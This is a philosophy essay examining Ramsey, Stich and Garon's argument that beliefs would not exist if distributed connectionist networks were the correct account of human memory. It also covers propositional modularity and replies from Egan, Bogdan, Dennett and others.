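# Propositional modularity and the connectionist argument for eliminativism

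## Eliminativism, commonsense psychology and two kinds of memory model

Eliminativism about the mind is the view that some of the mental states people ordinarily attribute to one another do not exist. Its usual targets are the propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, desiring or fearing that have a proposition as their content, as when someone believes that dogs have fur. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon (1990) argued that if human memory resembles a certain kind of neural network, there are no beliefs.

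Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought it too early to judge whether such networks are correct accounts of human memory, and argued only that if they are, there are no beliefs. A reader who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can use the same conditional to reject the networks as accounts of human memory, and the three expected critics of neural-network psychology to welcome it for that reason. Both uses rely on a conflict between the way these networks store what they have learned and a picture of belief that the three find in everyday thinking. They call this picture propositional modularity (roughly, that each belief is a separate inner state with effects of its own).

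### Commonsense psychology as a theory

People explain and predict one another's behavior by appealing to beliefs and desires. For example, John went to the kitchen because he wanted a beer and believed there was one in the refrigerator. Philosophers call the body of lore behind such explanations commonsense psychology, or folk psychology. Eliminativists usually begin by claiming that this lore is a theory and that beliefs and desires are its posits, much like the particles physicists posit to explain tracks in a detector.

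Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, gave the best-known defence of that claim. Explanations need laws, at least rough ones, and Churchland thought it easy to write down the laws behind everyday explanations. If someone believes that p, and believes that if p then q, then, barring confusion or distraction, they believe that q. If someone desires that p, believes that bringing about q would secure p, and is able to bring about q, then, barring conflicting desires or a preferred strategy, they bring about q. These laws have the same form as laws in physics. "Believes that p" has a slot for a proposition, just as "has a mass of n" has a slot for a number. The psychological laws use logical relations between propositions in the way that Newton's second law uses an arithmetical relation between numbers, since a body of mass m under a force f accelerates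 at f/m.

The idea goes back to a story Wilfrid Sellars told in 1956, which *What is folk psychology?* (Stich and Ravenscroft, 1994) retells. In the story, our ancestors have words only for public objects and behaviour. A genius named Jones notices that people act intelligently even when they are silent, and supposes that inner episodes, rather like unspoken speech, cause what they do. His companions learn to apply this theory to each other and then, with practice, to themselves, without first watching their own behaviour. They would end up talking about their thoughts exactly as we do. Yet any of their reports could be mistaken, and if Jones's theory was a bad one, all of them could be. Sellars himself thought the everyday framework broadly correct, but his story undermines the quickest reply to eliminativism, that each of us can look inward and find beliefs there.

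Many philosophers doubt that commonsense psychology is a theory. Stich and Ravenscroft point out that hardly anyone can state its principles, and they distinguish two things the term might mean: a theory that the brain represents and uses to predict behaviour, or a theory implicit in everyday talk about the mind. They add that, on some readings, commonsense psychology makes no claims and so cannot be false. Simulation theorists hold that we predict other people's behaviour without a theory, by running our own decision-making on pretend inputs. Bogdan (2015) regards commonsense psychology as a social practice of gathering and sharing information about other people, with no commitment to any particular architecture of the mind.

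Ramsey answers these objections in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* by arguing that an eliminativist needs only the premises that our concept of belief sets some requirements and that nothing in the world comes close to meeting them. Ramsey observes that cherubs belong to no quasi-scientific theory, but that this is no reason to think they might exist. The answer seems right, though it depends heavily on what exactly the concept of belief requires.

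In their 1990 paper, Ramsey and colleagues assume that commonsense psychology is a theory, while granting that the assumption is controversial. They add only the modest claim that the theory is incomplete and somewhat inaccurate, and so a likely candidate for replacement. Churchland was much harsher, complaining that commonsense psychology sheds almost no light on sleep, mental illness, learning or the ability to catch a fly ball on the run, and that it has barely advanced since Sophocles. Defenders replied that a theory can leave a great deal unexplained without being false. Ramsey and colleagues can avoid that dispute, since hardly anyone thinks common sense contains the whole of psychology.

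### What happens to the old entities when a theory falls

Everyone is an eliminativist about something. People once blamed witches for local calamities, then found better explanations and concluded that there were no witches. Chemists gave up phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies supposedly released. Physicists gave up caloric, the fluid they had identified with heat, and the luminiferous ether, the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled. In each case, a better theory had no role for the old entity.

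But the entities a theory posits can survive when the theory is replaced. Ptolemy was badly wrong about what the planets are and how they move, and Copernicus and Galileo gave a better account of the same objects. Sometimes the old entity is identified with something in the new theory, as when temperature turned out to be mean molecular kinetic energy and sound turned out to be a wave in a medium. The 1990 paper uses two terms that Steven Savitt introduced in the 1970s. A theory change is *ontologically conservative* if the new theory keeps the old entities or reduces them to its own, and *ontologically radical* if it does neither.

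Showing that commonsense psychology is a poor theory therefore does not show that beliefs are unreal. An eliminativist has to show that the change in theory would be radical, and Ramsey and colleagues openly acknowledge that nobody has a general test for this. On their account, the best anyone can do is ask whether the new theory contains anything to identify the old posits with. If the new posits strike us as "deeply and fundamentally different" from the old, it is reasonable to conclude that the old ones do not exist. Since no one can measure that sort of difference, the conclusion is "bound to be a judgment call".

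Caloric illustrates how people judge whether a rejected theory misdescribed something real or posited something that doesn't exist. In his short 1988 commentary *From connectionism to eliminativism*, Stich recounts that Lavoisier described caloric as an "exquisitely elastic fluid" that permeates all of nature, and that Sadi Carnot still pictured it flowing down a gradient from a reservoir of heat when he formulated the second law of thermodynamics. Caloric theory was serious science, and its predictions kept improving. The kinetic theory that replaced it explains heat by the motion of molecules, without any fluid. Hardly anyone insists that caloric *is* molecular motion and that Lavoisier merely had some of its properties wrong, because so little of what he said about caloric is true of moving molecules.

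Philosophers disagree about how much a new theory must differ from an old one before we should conclude that the things the old one posited don't exist. Paul Feyerabend was ready to suspect such a radical change even when the differences were fairly small. William Lycan was willing to give up large parts of the commonsense account of belief and still say that "belief" refers to a real inner state that we had described badly. Ramsey and colleagues objected that by this standard phlogiston exists too, since we could say that it is oxygen and that early chemists were just very wrong about it.

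Stich soon withdrew the objection. In *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), he argued that the step from "commonsense psychology is wrong about beliefs in many ways" to "there are no beliefs" needs a theory of reference, an account of what makes a word pick out a thing. If a word refers only to what fits nearly everything in the theory, then moderate errors are enough to eliminate an entity, and most of what science now posits will turn out not to exist. If a word can refer to a real kind however badly its users describe it, as Lycan thought, almost nothing can be eliminated. Stich came to doubt that there is a correct theory of reference for these cases, and so to doubt that eliminativism has determinate truth conditions. Ramsey replies in the encyclopedia entry that we need no agreed theory of reference to see that "demon" and "black bile" refer to nothing. That is true, but those are easy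 cases, and it remains open whether belief would be one.

W. V. O. Quine had already questioned the line between reduction and elimination in 1960, when he suggested that there might be no real difference between explaining mental states as bodily states and repudiating them in favour of bodily states. Tümkaya (2026), in *Method Before Ontology*, builds on this history to argue that eliminativism was primarily a policy for revising or retiring psychological concepts in response to science, and only secondarily a claim about what exists. Whether or not that history is right, the 1990 paper is about what exists, and its conclusion groups beliefs with caloric and phlogiston.

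Ramsey and colleagues have no test to apply, so they argue by comparing a model of memory that plainly allows for beliefs with one that, in their view, does not.

### Semantic networks

The model that has room for beliefs is a semantic network of the kind that the psychologists Allan Collins and Ross Quillian popularized around 1970. Each proposition in memory has its own node, which labelled links connect to the concepts involved. The node for "cats have paws", for example, is linked to *cat* and *paws*. When someone asks the system a question, activation starts at the concepts mentioned and spreads along the links until it reaches an answer. With some assumptions about how activation spreads, the model predicts how quickly and accurately people will answer, and psychologists can test those predictions.

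One can remove "cats have paws" from this memory by deleting one node and its links, without changing any other proposition. One can also ask which propositions a particular search activated. A search about dogs may well end without activating the node for cats and paws. The theory also treats remembering a given proposition as a state that different people can share and that obeys laws. For example, people who are told that the policeman arrested the hippie will remember it with a certain probability, however much they differ otherwise.

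Other models of the time had these features. Some stored beliefs as sentence-like strings that the system copied from long-term memory into a small working memory. Others stored them as rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". According to Ramsey and colleagues, nearly every psychological model of memory for propositions before connectionism, apart from the behaviourists', was of this broad type. If one of them turned out to be correct, the change from common sense to science would be conservative, because we could identify a node or a string as what people had been calling a belief.

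### Connectionist networks

A connectionist network has no such nodes. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, describes it as a large set of simple computing elements, called units, working in parallel. Each unit has a number, its activation value, and each connection between units has another number, its weight. The influence of one unit on the next is the first unit's activation multiplied by the weight between them. A positive weight pushes the receiving unit up and a negative weight pushes it down. Many networks also give each unit a bias, a constant that goes into its sum whatever the input. For a unit *j* that receives connections from units *i*, the rule is

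*a*ⱼ = *f*(*b*ⱼ + Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢ)

where *a* is activation, *w* weight, *b* bias, and *f* a simple function that often squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1.

In the simplest design, the units form layers. The experimenter sets the activations of the *input units* to encode something such as a question or a word. Activation then passes through weighted connections to the *hidden units*, and from there to the *output units*, whose activations encode the answer. These activations last only while the network is processing that input, but the weights and biases persist from one input to the next, so connectionists usually regard them as where the network stores its knowledge.

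A training program sets the weights. In the most widely used method, backpropagation, they start at random values. The program presents an example, compares the output with the correct answer, and works backwards from the error to calculate how each weight contributed to it. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, before moving to the next example. Training can take hundreds of thousands of these adjustments. The program never specifies what any hidden unit should stand for. If a unit comes to stand for anything, it does so as a result of training the network to produce correct outputs.

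The representations that emerge in a network are often hard to interpret. In a *localist* network, a single unit or a small cluster stands for a definite thing. If one unit stands for being a dog and another for having fur, a strong positive weight from the first to the second looks much like a record that dogs have fur. In a *distributed* representation, many units or weights together represent one item, and none represents it alone. An example is NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* reports that NETtalk came to distinguish consonants from vowels through a characteristic pattern of activity for each across all the hidden units, with no unit devoted to either.

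Storage is *superposed* when the same weights hold many items, so that each weight helps to store all of them. A network could spread each item over fifty weights without superposition, if no two items shared any weights. In the 1980s, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to produce the past tenses of 460 English verbs, all stored in one set of weights. When they added many regular verbs to its training, it began to produce forms like "broked", a mistake that children also make. Further training corrected the mistake.

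For example, suppose a network has two input units, one output unit and no bias, and its output is the weighted sum of its inputs. Let the input (1, 1) encode one proposition and (1, −1) another, and let an output of 1 mean "true" and 0 mean "false". With both weights at ½, the network outputs "true" for the first proposition and "false" for the second. For it to output "true" for both, the weights must be 1 and 0. Both weights therefore change, even though the output for the first proposition stays the same. In a semantic network, the same revision would add a node and leave the rest unchanged.

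### From 1983 to 1990

Stich had already argued against belief on other grounds in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), before these networks became popular. As Stich later summarised the case, everyday attributions of content are vague, shift with context, and depend on how similar the believer is to the person doing the attributing, so a science that aims to explain behaviour should not sort mental states by them. This does not show that there are no beliefs, as Stich recognised at the time. Chairs and articles of clothing are poor scientific categories too, and they exist. The book also contained the cluster of claims that the 1990 paper reused as propositional modularity.

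In 1988 Smolensky wrote that connectionism had gone in about five years from an obscure cult to a movement whose conferences had begun to resemble "connectionist pep rallies". Smolensky still thought it far from clear that the networks had the computational power for high-level thought. Connectionism challenged what Smolensky called the symbolic paradigm, which models thinking as the manipulation of symbols that refer to things in the world. In the proposed replacement, which Smolensky called subsymbolic, the activities of many units together play the role of one symbol, and precise laws of cognition hold only at this finer grain. Smolensky compared the relation between the subsymbolic and symbolic paradigms to that between quantum and classical mechanics.

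Stich's commentary, in the same issue of the journal, started from the comparison with classical and quantum mechanics. If quantum mechanics is right, classical mechanics is false, so Smolensky would presumably grant that symbolic theories are false if the subsymbolic account is right. Stich argued that the symbols those theories posit would then not exist either. Suppose someone who believed that the hippie touched the debutante comes to think otherwise. A symbolic model adds a "not" to one discrete structure. A network changes its answer from yes to no by readjusting weights throughout, and in general no identifiable cluster of elements represents the proposition both before and after. Stich thought this made mental symbols look more like caloric, which does not exist, than like the planets, which exist even though Ptolemy's theory of them was false. In the commentary he discussed only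 symbols in scientific models and left folk psychology "for another occasion". He took it up two years later in the paper with Ramsey and Garon.

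## What propositional modularity requires and how the argument runs

Propositional modularity is the claim that beliefs and other propositional attitudes are functionally discrete, are semantically interpretable, and help to cause other attitudes and ultimately behaviour. It is different from the modularity of Jerry Fodor's better-known "modules", which are self-contained mental systems such as the one for recognising speech. Ramsey and colleagues think that everyday psychology is committed to attitudes having all three features, so that nothing could be a belief in the ordinary sense without them. Their evidence for this commitment is mostly a few stories that people naturally tell about one another, and their case depends heavily on how well those stories support it.

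### Forgetting one thing

Ramsey and colleagues argue that people think of beliefs as functionally discrete, meaning that a person can gain or lose one belief while the others stay as they were. For them, the plainest evidence is that it makes sense to say that Henry woke from a nap and had forgotten that the car keys were in the refrigerator, but had forgotten nothing else.

Beliefs can still depend heavily on each other. Someone who had never heard of cars, keys or refrigerators could not have believed what Henry believed. When somebody tells Henry where the keys are, he will probably conclude that they are not in the ignition. But he may not, and people sometimes search the bedroom for keys they have long believed to be in the refrigerator.

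It is hard to say how much background a belief needs. In *Replies to Critics*, Stich returns to an example from his 1983 book, which he based on a real patient. Mrs T, born in 1880, followed politics closely, and the assassination of President McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Near the end, when someone asked what had happened to McKinley, she could still reply that he was assassinated, but she could not say whether assassinated people die, or whether she herself was dead. Stich thought that by then common sense would no longer credit her with the belief about McKinley, because she had lost the beliefs around it.

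Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, raises a smaller difficulty. Suppose Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone. He then also stops believing that he unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone, which we ordinarily count as different beliefs. Egan therefore doubts that anyone loses only one belief at a time, though she accepts that common sense is committed to something like propositional modularity. The claim should therefore be loosened to say that a person can lose a belief and those closely related to it while keeping nearly all the others. This looser claim is still enough for the argument, which concerns memory systems where no part belongs to one belief or even to a small group of related beliefs.

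Items in a memory can be functionally discrete even if they are not each stored in one place. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory, where casual inspection would not find it. Yet someone who knew the right addresses could erase that sentence and leave every other one intact. Items are not functionally discrete when whatever helps to store one also helps to store many others, so that none can be erased separately.

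Henry's story is compatible with storage of that kind. Even a network with two weights can switch from "true" to "false" on one proposition and still answer "true" to another, provided both weights change. If we judge by its answers, it has lost one belief and kept the other, although no separate state has disappeared. To show that common sense requires separate states, Ramsey and colleagues need examples of beliefs and desires that a person has all along but that are only sometimes active.

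### Two reasons for one action

Alice wanted to send some e-mail and believed she could do it from her office. She also wanted to talk to her research assistant and believed he would be there. She went to the office. Either pair of attitudes, or both together, could have caused her to go, and common sense treats which did as an empirical question. Perhaps she went only because she wanted to talk to her assistant. In that case her desire to send e-mail played no part, though she had it the whole time, and it might well have led her to go if she had not wanted to talk to him.

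The other example concerns inference. The butler has told Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is no longer running. Either belief is enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying, and he does. He may have relied on the belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both. He may also have reached the conclusion some time ago and only be reporting it now. He could have known for years that the hotel closes out of season without using that knowledge here.

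These examples matter more to the argument than Henry's does. They require a belief to be a state that can cause something on one occasion and do nothing on another, while the person has it on both. Beliefs would fail this condition if talk of them merely summarised a person's behaviour, or if whatever stored them always acted as a whole, so that the belief about the hotel could never have an effect without the belief about the train.

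Ramsey and colleagues do not say that a belief must have parts arranged like the words of a sentence, and a memory with one simple switch for each proposition might satisfy their condition. Bogdan (2015), in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, thinks that this is too weak. On his reading, beliefs must have their effects because they are discrete and have content, and he sees no way for a belief's content to affect what it causes unless the belief has parts that the system can recombine. He also points out that everyday attributions are sensitive to those parts. Someone can believe that Mark Twain wrote a novel without believing that Samuel Clemens did. That may be a good reason to want a stronger thesis, but the 1990 argument does not need one. In his later summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey makes the broader complaint that the networks lack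 causally distinct structures of any sort that stand for particular states of affairs, not just sentence-like ones.

### Why "believes that p" is a projectable predicate

A belief is semantically interpretable if it has content, meaning that it represents something as being so. Ramsey and colleagues require more than semantic interpretability, because everyday generalisations about the mind routinely mention content. People who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby. People who believe that snow in the mountains delays the train, and then hear that it has snowed there, typically come to believe that the train will be late. English speakers who say "There is a cat in the yard" typically believe that there is a cat in the yard. In each case, the belief has the causes and effects it does because it is the belief *that p*.

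Common sense treats "believes that p" as projectable, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. If every copper wire we have tested conducts electricity, we expect the next one to conduct it too, so "conducts electricity" is projectable for copper. But if everything on Alice's desk happens to have arrived on a Tuesday, we have no reason to expect the next thing to arrive on a Tuesday. A projectable predicate picks out a real kind, about which there are laws to find. Common sense treats "believes that the train will be late" this way because we expect people who share that belief to behave alike in some respects, such as not hurrying to the platform, however different they are otherwise.

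States could fail this condition by having no content that anyone could state. They could also have content and still fail it, if the states underlying different people's belief that dogs have fur had nothing in common that a psychological law could mention. Ramsey and colleagues think this would be true of people whose memories worked like the networks in their 1990 paper. The requirement is compatible with Stich's 1983 view that a science of behaviour should not sort mental states by content, because it describes what common sense already does rather than what science should do.

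### Individual efficacy

The argument depends mainly on a consequence of the three claims taken together. Suppose that Clouseau's belief about the hotel is a separate state, that we can identify it by its content, and that it is the sort of state that causes inferences. Then, when he concludes that the butler is lying, that state either is or is not among the causes. Stich, borrowing from the philosopher Andy Clark, calls this the principle of individual efficacy. According to the principle, it usually makes sense to ask whether a particular belief played a causal role in a particular episode, and the question usually has a definite answer, even if nobody, including Clouseau, knows it. Because the principle covers only what is usually the case, a few borderline cases would not refute it, but a memory about which the question never had an answer would.

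Individual efficacy follows from propositional modularity, but people can accept individual efficacy for other reasons. Clark accepts it and rejects propositional modularity, because he thinks that facts about what a person would have done without a belief can determine whether the belief was a cause. So the argument is a problem even for people who doubt that beliefs are separate inner states, if they think there is a fact about what Clouseau based his conclusion on.

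### The argument

The argument can now go into numbered steps.

1. Commonsense psychology is committed to propositional modularity, and therefore to individual efficacy.
2. In a certain class of connectionist networks, no discrete state represents a single proposition and plays a causal role in some episodes but not in others.
3. So if networks of that class are the correct account of human memory, nothing in human memory can plausibly be identified with a belief.
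4. If nothing in the correct account of human memory can plausibly be identified with a belief, there are no beliefs.
5. So if networks of that class are the correct account of human memory, there are no beliefs.

Most of the dispute has been about steps 1 and 2. Egan reconstructs the claim about networks as a premise and a conclusion. The premise is that no discrete part of the network represents a given proposition, and the conclusion is that the representation of that proposition plays no causal role in what the network computes. Egan objects that this follows only if a representation must be a discrete part to have effects, and that Ramsey and colleagues never argue for this. To justify the inference, she thinks, they would have to show that distributed representations have no effects at all.

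That seems to ask too much of them. Ramsey and colleagues agree that what a network has stored affects what it does, since many weights, biases and hidden units contribute to every answer. But they argue that these contributions do not divide up by proposition, so it could not be true that the information about the hotel affected an answer and the information about the train did not. Egan is right, though, that the lack of discrete parts does not establish this by itself, because there might be some other way to attribute an answer to one stored item and not another.

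### Which networks the argument covers

Ramsey and colleagues restrict their claim to networks with three features. They admit that these features do not define a class with precise boundaries, but think it is enough if a significant number of networks clearly belong to it.

The argument applies only to networks whose weights and biases encode information in such a widely distributed way that nobody can isolate the part that represents a given proposition. This excludes localist networks. Smolensky had noticed a practical drawback of distributed networks: when one fails because it has misrepresented its surroundings, its builder cannot in general trace the failure to any particular component.

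The hidden units must also lack any comfortable symbolic interpretation, meaning that no single unit or small group of units straightforwardly stands for a feature such as having fur. Ramsey and colleagues suspect that networks like this may always store information in a widely distributed way. But widely distributed storage does not imply that the units lack a symbolic interpretation, since each unit could stand for something recognisable while the weights between the units held many propositions at once.

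The remaining restriction is that the connectionist network must be offered as a model of cognition, not of the machinery that carries cognition out. A description of a computer's circuits does not compete with a description of the program it runs. Similarly, if a connectionist network only showed how neurons might implement a semantic network, the propositions would still be there in the semantic network, and so would the beliefs. The argument therefore requires connectionist networks that compete with semantic networks as accounts of memory, so that both cannot be right. This restriction relies on the notion of a level of explanation, which Ramsey and colleagues concede is far from clear.

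Smolensky's comparison with quantum and classical mechanics illustrates competition at a single level, but Ramsey and colleagues point out that the change in physics was arguably ontologically conservative. They think the case of caloric is the better match, but that is what their argument is supposed to show, so they cannot also use it as evidence.

### Running the argument backwards

Because the thesis is a conditional, anyone who is certain that there are beliefs can use it to argue against the networks, which Corbi (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, calls the "inverted reading". The critics whom Ramsey and colleagues had in mind were Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had published a long critique of connectionism in 1988. Fodor had even suggested part of the argument to Ramsey and colleagues. According to Corbi, Fodor and Pylyshyn held that networks could account for beliefs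 only by implementing a system of symbols. They could therefore accept the conditional without giving anything up, since they already thought that a network that competed with symbolic models would be a bad theory of the mind.

The conditional form also lets Ramsey and colleagues set aside criticism of the networks. Daniel Dennett, among others, doubted that a network that handles fifteen or twenty propositions could grow to handle thousands. Critics also pointed out that people can learn where the car keys are from hearing it once, whereas a network needs massive retraining to learn a new proposition. Ramsey and colleagues had answers to some of these criticisms but said they did not need them. If the critics were right, the conditional's antecedent would be false, which would make the conditional true, and they would "win by default". This is logically correct, but a conditional that is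 true only because its antecedent is false doesn't show whether distributed storage and belief conflict.

Running the argument backwards to refute a theory of memory has its own weakness, because it requires certainty both that beliefs exist and that propositional modularity describes them correctly. Someone who is sure only that beliefs exist can keep the networks and reject the claim that common sense requires propositional modularity. Bogdan objects to any use of everyday psychology to attack a rival theory of the mind. He observes that researchers judge these models on matters such as memory retrieval and the formation of past tenses, about which people have few commonsense opinions.

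### From a false theory to no beliefs

Step 4 infers that there are no beliefs from the claim that nothing in the network fits the description of a belief. Ramsey and colleagues defend this inference mainly by analogy with caloric and phlogiston.

Stich gave up that step in 1991, when he came to think that no theory of reference could settle the matter. Philosophers test theories of reference against people's intuitions about what words refer to. Stich found that when people imagine rejecting one tenet of a theory after another, they often stop having clear intuitions about whether its terms refer to anything.

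Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, later found a simpler objection. Eliminativists can say that "belief" refers only to things that fit most of what commonsense psychology claims about beliefs, and that nothing does. To conclude that there are no beliefs, they also need the principle that something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it. Bishop and Stich agree that any relation that deserves the name "reference" must satisfy this seemingly trivial principle. Eliminativists therefore have to show that the relation they have described satisfies it, and Bishop and Stich knew of nobody who had tried. Lycan's argument that beliefs exist has the same gap, so the objection doesn't support the existence of beliefs either. Still, a review of *Stich and His Critics* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* notes the irony that Stich became much less of an eliminativist as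 he worked more closely with scientific psychology, and that his later models of the mind contained "belief boxes".

Without step 4, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that commonsense psychology is wrong about what beliefs are like if these networks are the correct account of human memory. Egan's reconstruction stops at about that point, with the conclusion that commonsense psychology would be false.

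## Whether commonsense psychology is committed to propositional modularity

Ramsey and colleagues infer from the way people talk about Henry, Alice and Clouseau that everyday psychology is committed to propositional modularity. This claim has a modest and a demanding reading. On the modest reading, people describe beliefs as states that someone can have or lack separately and that have separate effects, but leave open what in the head makes these descriptions true. On the demanding reading, people are also committed to the view that whatever mechanism stores beliefs has a separate part for each one. The networks in the 1990 argument plainly conflict with the demanding reading, but it is much less clear that they conflict with the modest one.

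### Discrete causes without discrete parts

Egan accepts the modest reading, provided it allows that a person who forgets one thing also forgets its close consequences, but she rejects the demanding reading. Suppose the scattered set of weights and units that holds Clouseau's information about the hotel appears in none of the laws that connectionists discover. Researchers might talk about that set only because it helps them keep track of what the network is doing. Egan argues that Clouseau's belief about the hotel could still be a cause of his conclusion.

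Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Molecular geneticists treat this gene as a distinct thing with a distinct effect on the body. Biochemists have no law about its particular chemical structure, and to them it may be an arbitrary collection of molecules with no role of its own. Yet nobody concludes that the gene does nothing. Egan thinks the same holds of beliefs. Propositional modularity is a feature of how everyday psychology describes them, and a theory of the underlying mechanisms need not divide things up in the same way.

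The gene is an awkward example, because long before 1995 biologists had traced sickle-cell anaemia to a change in a single base of DNA. A chemist can identify the altered stretch and could in principle change it back without changing the rest of the genome. So the gene is discrete in exactly the sense that Ramsey and colleagues say a proposition stored in a network is not. The example supports only the narrower point that a structure can have effects without appearing in the laws of the science that studies its parts.

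A tank of compressed gas would make Egan's case better. The same molecules give the gas both its pressure and its temperature, with no group responsible for just one of them. Yet an engineer can discover that the tank burst because the pressure was too high and not because heat had weakened the steel. So two properties can have separate effects without belonging to separate parts. But the engineer's conclusion makes sense because physicists know how to calculate each quantity from the motion of the molecules, and how to change one while holding the other fixed. Egan says little about how anyone could do the same for two beliefs stored in the same weights. She observes that adjusting a distributed network's weights can change what it represents, even if it is hard to see which adjustment would change a given proposition. She also cites a very simple network in which Malcolm Forster and Eric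 Saidel could add or delete a single representation.

Egan also points out that nobody expects to find a separate piece of neural tissue for each item in a symbolic model of memory. So if beliefs had to be discrete at every level of description, they would probably not qualify even if the semantic network were the correct theory. Ramsey and colleagues can reply that beliefs need to be discrete only at the level at which psychologists describe cognition, but they then need a reason why commonsense psychology should be committed to discreteness at that level in particular.

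Symbolic models have a related difficulty at the psychological level itself. People have far more beliefs than any memory could store individually, so defenders of these models suppose that the mind stores only some core beliefs explicitly and that people hold the rest by being disposed to think or act in certain ways. According to Egan, they have not explained how these dispositional beliefs could come to play a part in reasoning. If every belief had to be a separately stored item, most of what people believe would not meet that requirement, even on the theories most favourable to belief.

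### Egan's minimal view

Egan argues that everyday psychology does not require a discrete part for each belief. On her view, which she calls minimalism, beliefs are inner states with content and with typical causes and effects. Rough everyday laws describe these causes and effects. For instance, someone who fears that something will happen does not, other things being equal, want it to happen. None of these laws specifies what the states are made of or how a mind stores them. Egan contrasts minimalism with "extravagant" views, on which everyday psychology is committed to beliefs being sentence-like or having discrete computational parts. Defenders of belief who hope that symbolic models will vindicate it hold such views as often as eliminativists do, and she thinks the case for belief is stronger without their support.

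Egan's evidence is that people agree strikingly often about who believes what, although they have very different ideas, or none, about what a belief is. Their predictions would be the same if beliefs were computational states, large neural structures or some "mysterious soulstuff" to which the contrast between local and global storage hardly applies. Children have the concepts of belief, desire and intention by the age of six or seven. Younger children often attribute beliefs wrongly, but there is no evidence that older children do better because they know more about cognitive architecture. Some have suggested that children picture all causes as something like colliding billiard balls. Egan replies that even if they do, this would not tell us how they think beliefs are realised.

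For evidence about adults, Egan turns to attribution theory, the branch of social psychology that studies how people explain behaviour. People explain an athlete's extraordinary effort despite adversity partly by her belief that she is the best at her sport, and attribution theorists take them to be citing a cause. Egan finds no sign in this research that people share any view about the mechanisms behind such causes.

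This shows that people have few opinions about cognitive architecture, but it is weaker evidence about their commitments, since people can be committed to things they have never considered. Anyone who says that it rained last night is committed to the falsity of every theory on which it stayed dry, including theories they have never heard of. Likewise, a six-year-old who says that her brother went to the kitchen for a biscuit, and not to see the dog, is committed to whatever must be true for her to be right.

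Even if minimalism is right, everyday psychology could be refuted. Egan imagines a robot whose limbs and speech organs Martian scientists work by remote control. It behaves exactly like a human being and would do so in any circumstances. We could predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, but that behaviour would not come from beliefs and desires of its own, and it may not have any. If most apparent human beings were like this, the everyday laws about what people do because of their beliefs and desires would be false. Egan concludes that a believer must satisfy an "autonomy condition", which rules out an outside agent working its body. She thinks courts already recognise something similar, since they would not convict a man of murder for killing someone under a hypnotist's control, unless he had paid the hypnotist to suggest it.

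Egan thinks that only fantastic discoveries of this sort would clearly refute everyday psychology. That seems too generous to everyday psychology. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up each reply in an immense table of possible conversations. No outside agent controls the machine while it runs, so it seems to satisfy the autonomy condition, but nothing in it has the role of a desire for a beer or a belief that there is one in the refrigerator. If Egan counted the machine as a believer, her insistence on inner causes would make no difference. Her talk of states with the right causal roles suggests that she would not. In that case, everyday psychology does place some demand on how a mind is organised, and researchers would have to find out whether a distributed network meets it.

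### Bogdan's case for indifference

Bogdan denies that everyday psychology is committed to an architecture that science could refute. He presents eliminativists with a dilemma. If everyday psychology is committed only to some mechanism implementing beliefs, much as some arrangement of paper transactions implements an exchange of money, connectionism could hardly refute that commitment. If it is committed to a particular kind of mechanism, discoveries about networks could refute it, but someone has to show that people actually have this commitment. Bogdan considers the evidence philosophers have offered and finds none of it good enough.

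Introspection, for instance, gives little support to the idea of an orderly inner system of separate items. When Bogdan thinks spontaneously, he notices mostly loose, half-formed ideas that sensations and memories keep interrupting. He remarks that if this were evidence about the mind's architecture, connectionism would win "hands down". People do find their thoughts neatly structured when they talk to themselves or prepare an argument, but they are then observing the mind's output, which may not resemble the mechanism that produced it.

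The sentences people use to attribute beliefs are also a poor guide to how the mind is structured. Bogdan can truly say that David believes the sand is hot even if David speaks a different language, or is a small child or a chimpanzee with no language. Since the sentence can be true of such different Davids, it can hardly describe a particular structure in his head. People also say both that a woman saw the boat and that she saw that it was a boat, and nobody infers that she has one visual system for objects and another for facts. Bogdan thinks nobody has found a systematic way to infer the structure of a mind from the structure of such reports, and he doubts that there is one.

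He suggests that everyday psychology may work as well as it does because it ignores mechanisms. People treat each other as agents who solve problems and deliberate, and very different mechanisms could solve the same problem. Similarly, someone can handle furniture competently without having any view about atoms.

These are good objections to philosophers who think that the grammar of a belief report mirrors something in the brain. They are less effective against the 1990 paper, which relies mainly on what people say about causes. Bogdan grants that everyday psychology assumes some unspecified mental causation, but suggests that the causal roles it assigns to beliefs may not be meant to match the actual causal paths in the mind. If so, he needs to explain what people are disagreeing about when they disagree over why Alice went to the office.

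### Craft, theory and opinion

Dennett (1991), in *Two Contrasts*, replied directly to Ramsey and colleagues, among others. He thinks of everyday psychology as a craft rather than a theory. People learn to anticipate one another much as they learn to anticipate what a spilled liquid will do, and they never put most of this skill into words. He calls what they say about the craft its "ideology", which could be false even though the craft works very well. So even if people describe beliefs as separate objects in the head, their skill in predicting each other may not depend on that description.

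Stich and Ravenscroft allow that a connectionist network might underlie our ability to attribute beliefs. If what the network stores had no natural translation into sentences, the ability would involve no claims that could be false. This is an odd result for the 1990 argument, because the more of the mind connectionism explains, the more likely it is that this ability depends on a network that contains no principle of propositional modularity.

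Eliminativists can avoid this by criticising a theory that systematises the generalisations about the mind that people readily accept. Stich and Ravenscroft's example is that a normal person who watches a traffic light change from red to green usually comes to believe that it has changed. But they warn that several equally simple theories might fit all such generalisations. If one of those theories included propositional modularity and another did not, there might be no fact about whether common sense is committed to it.

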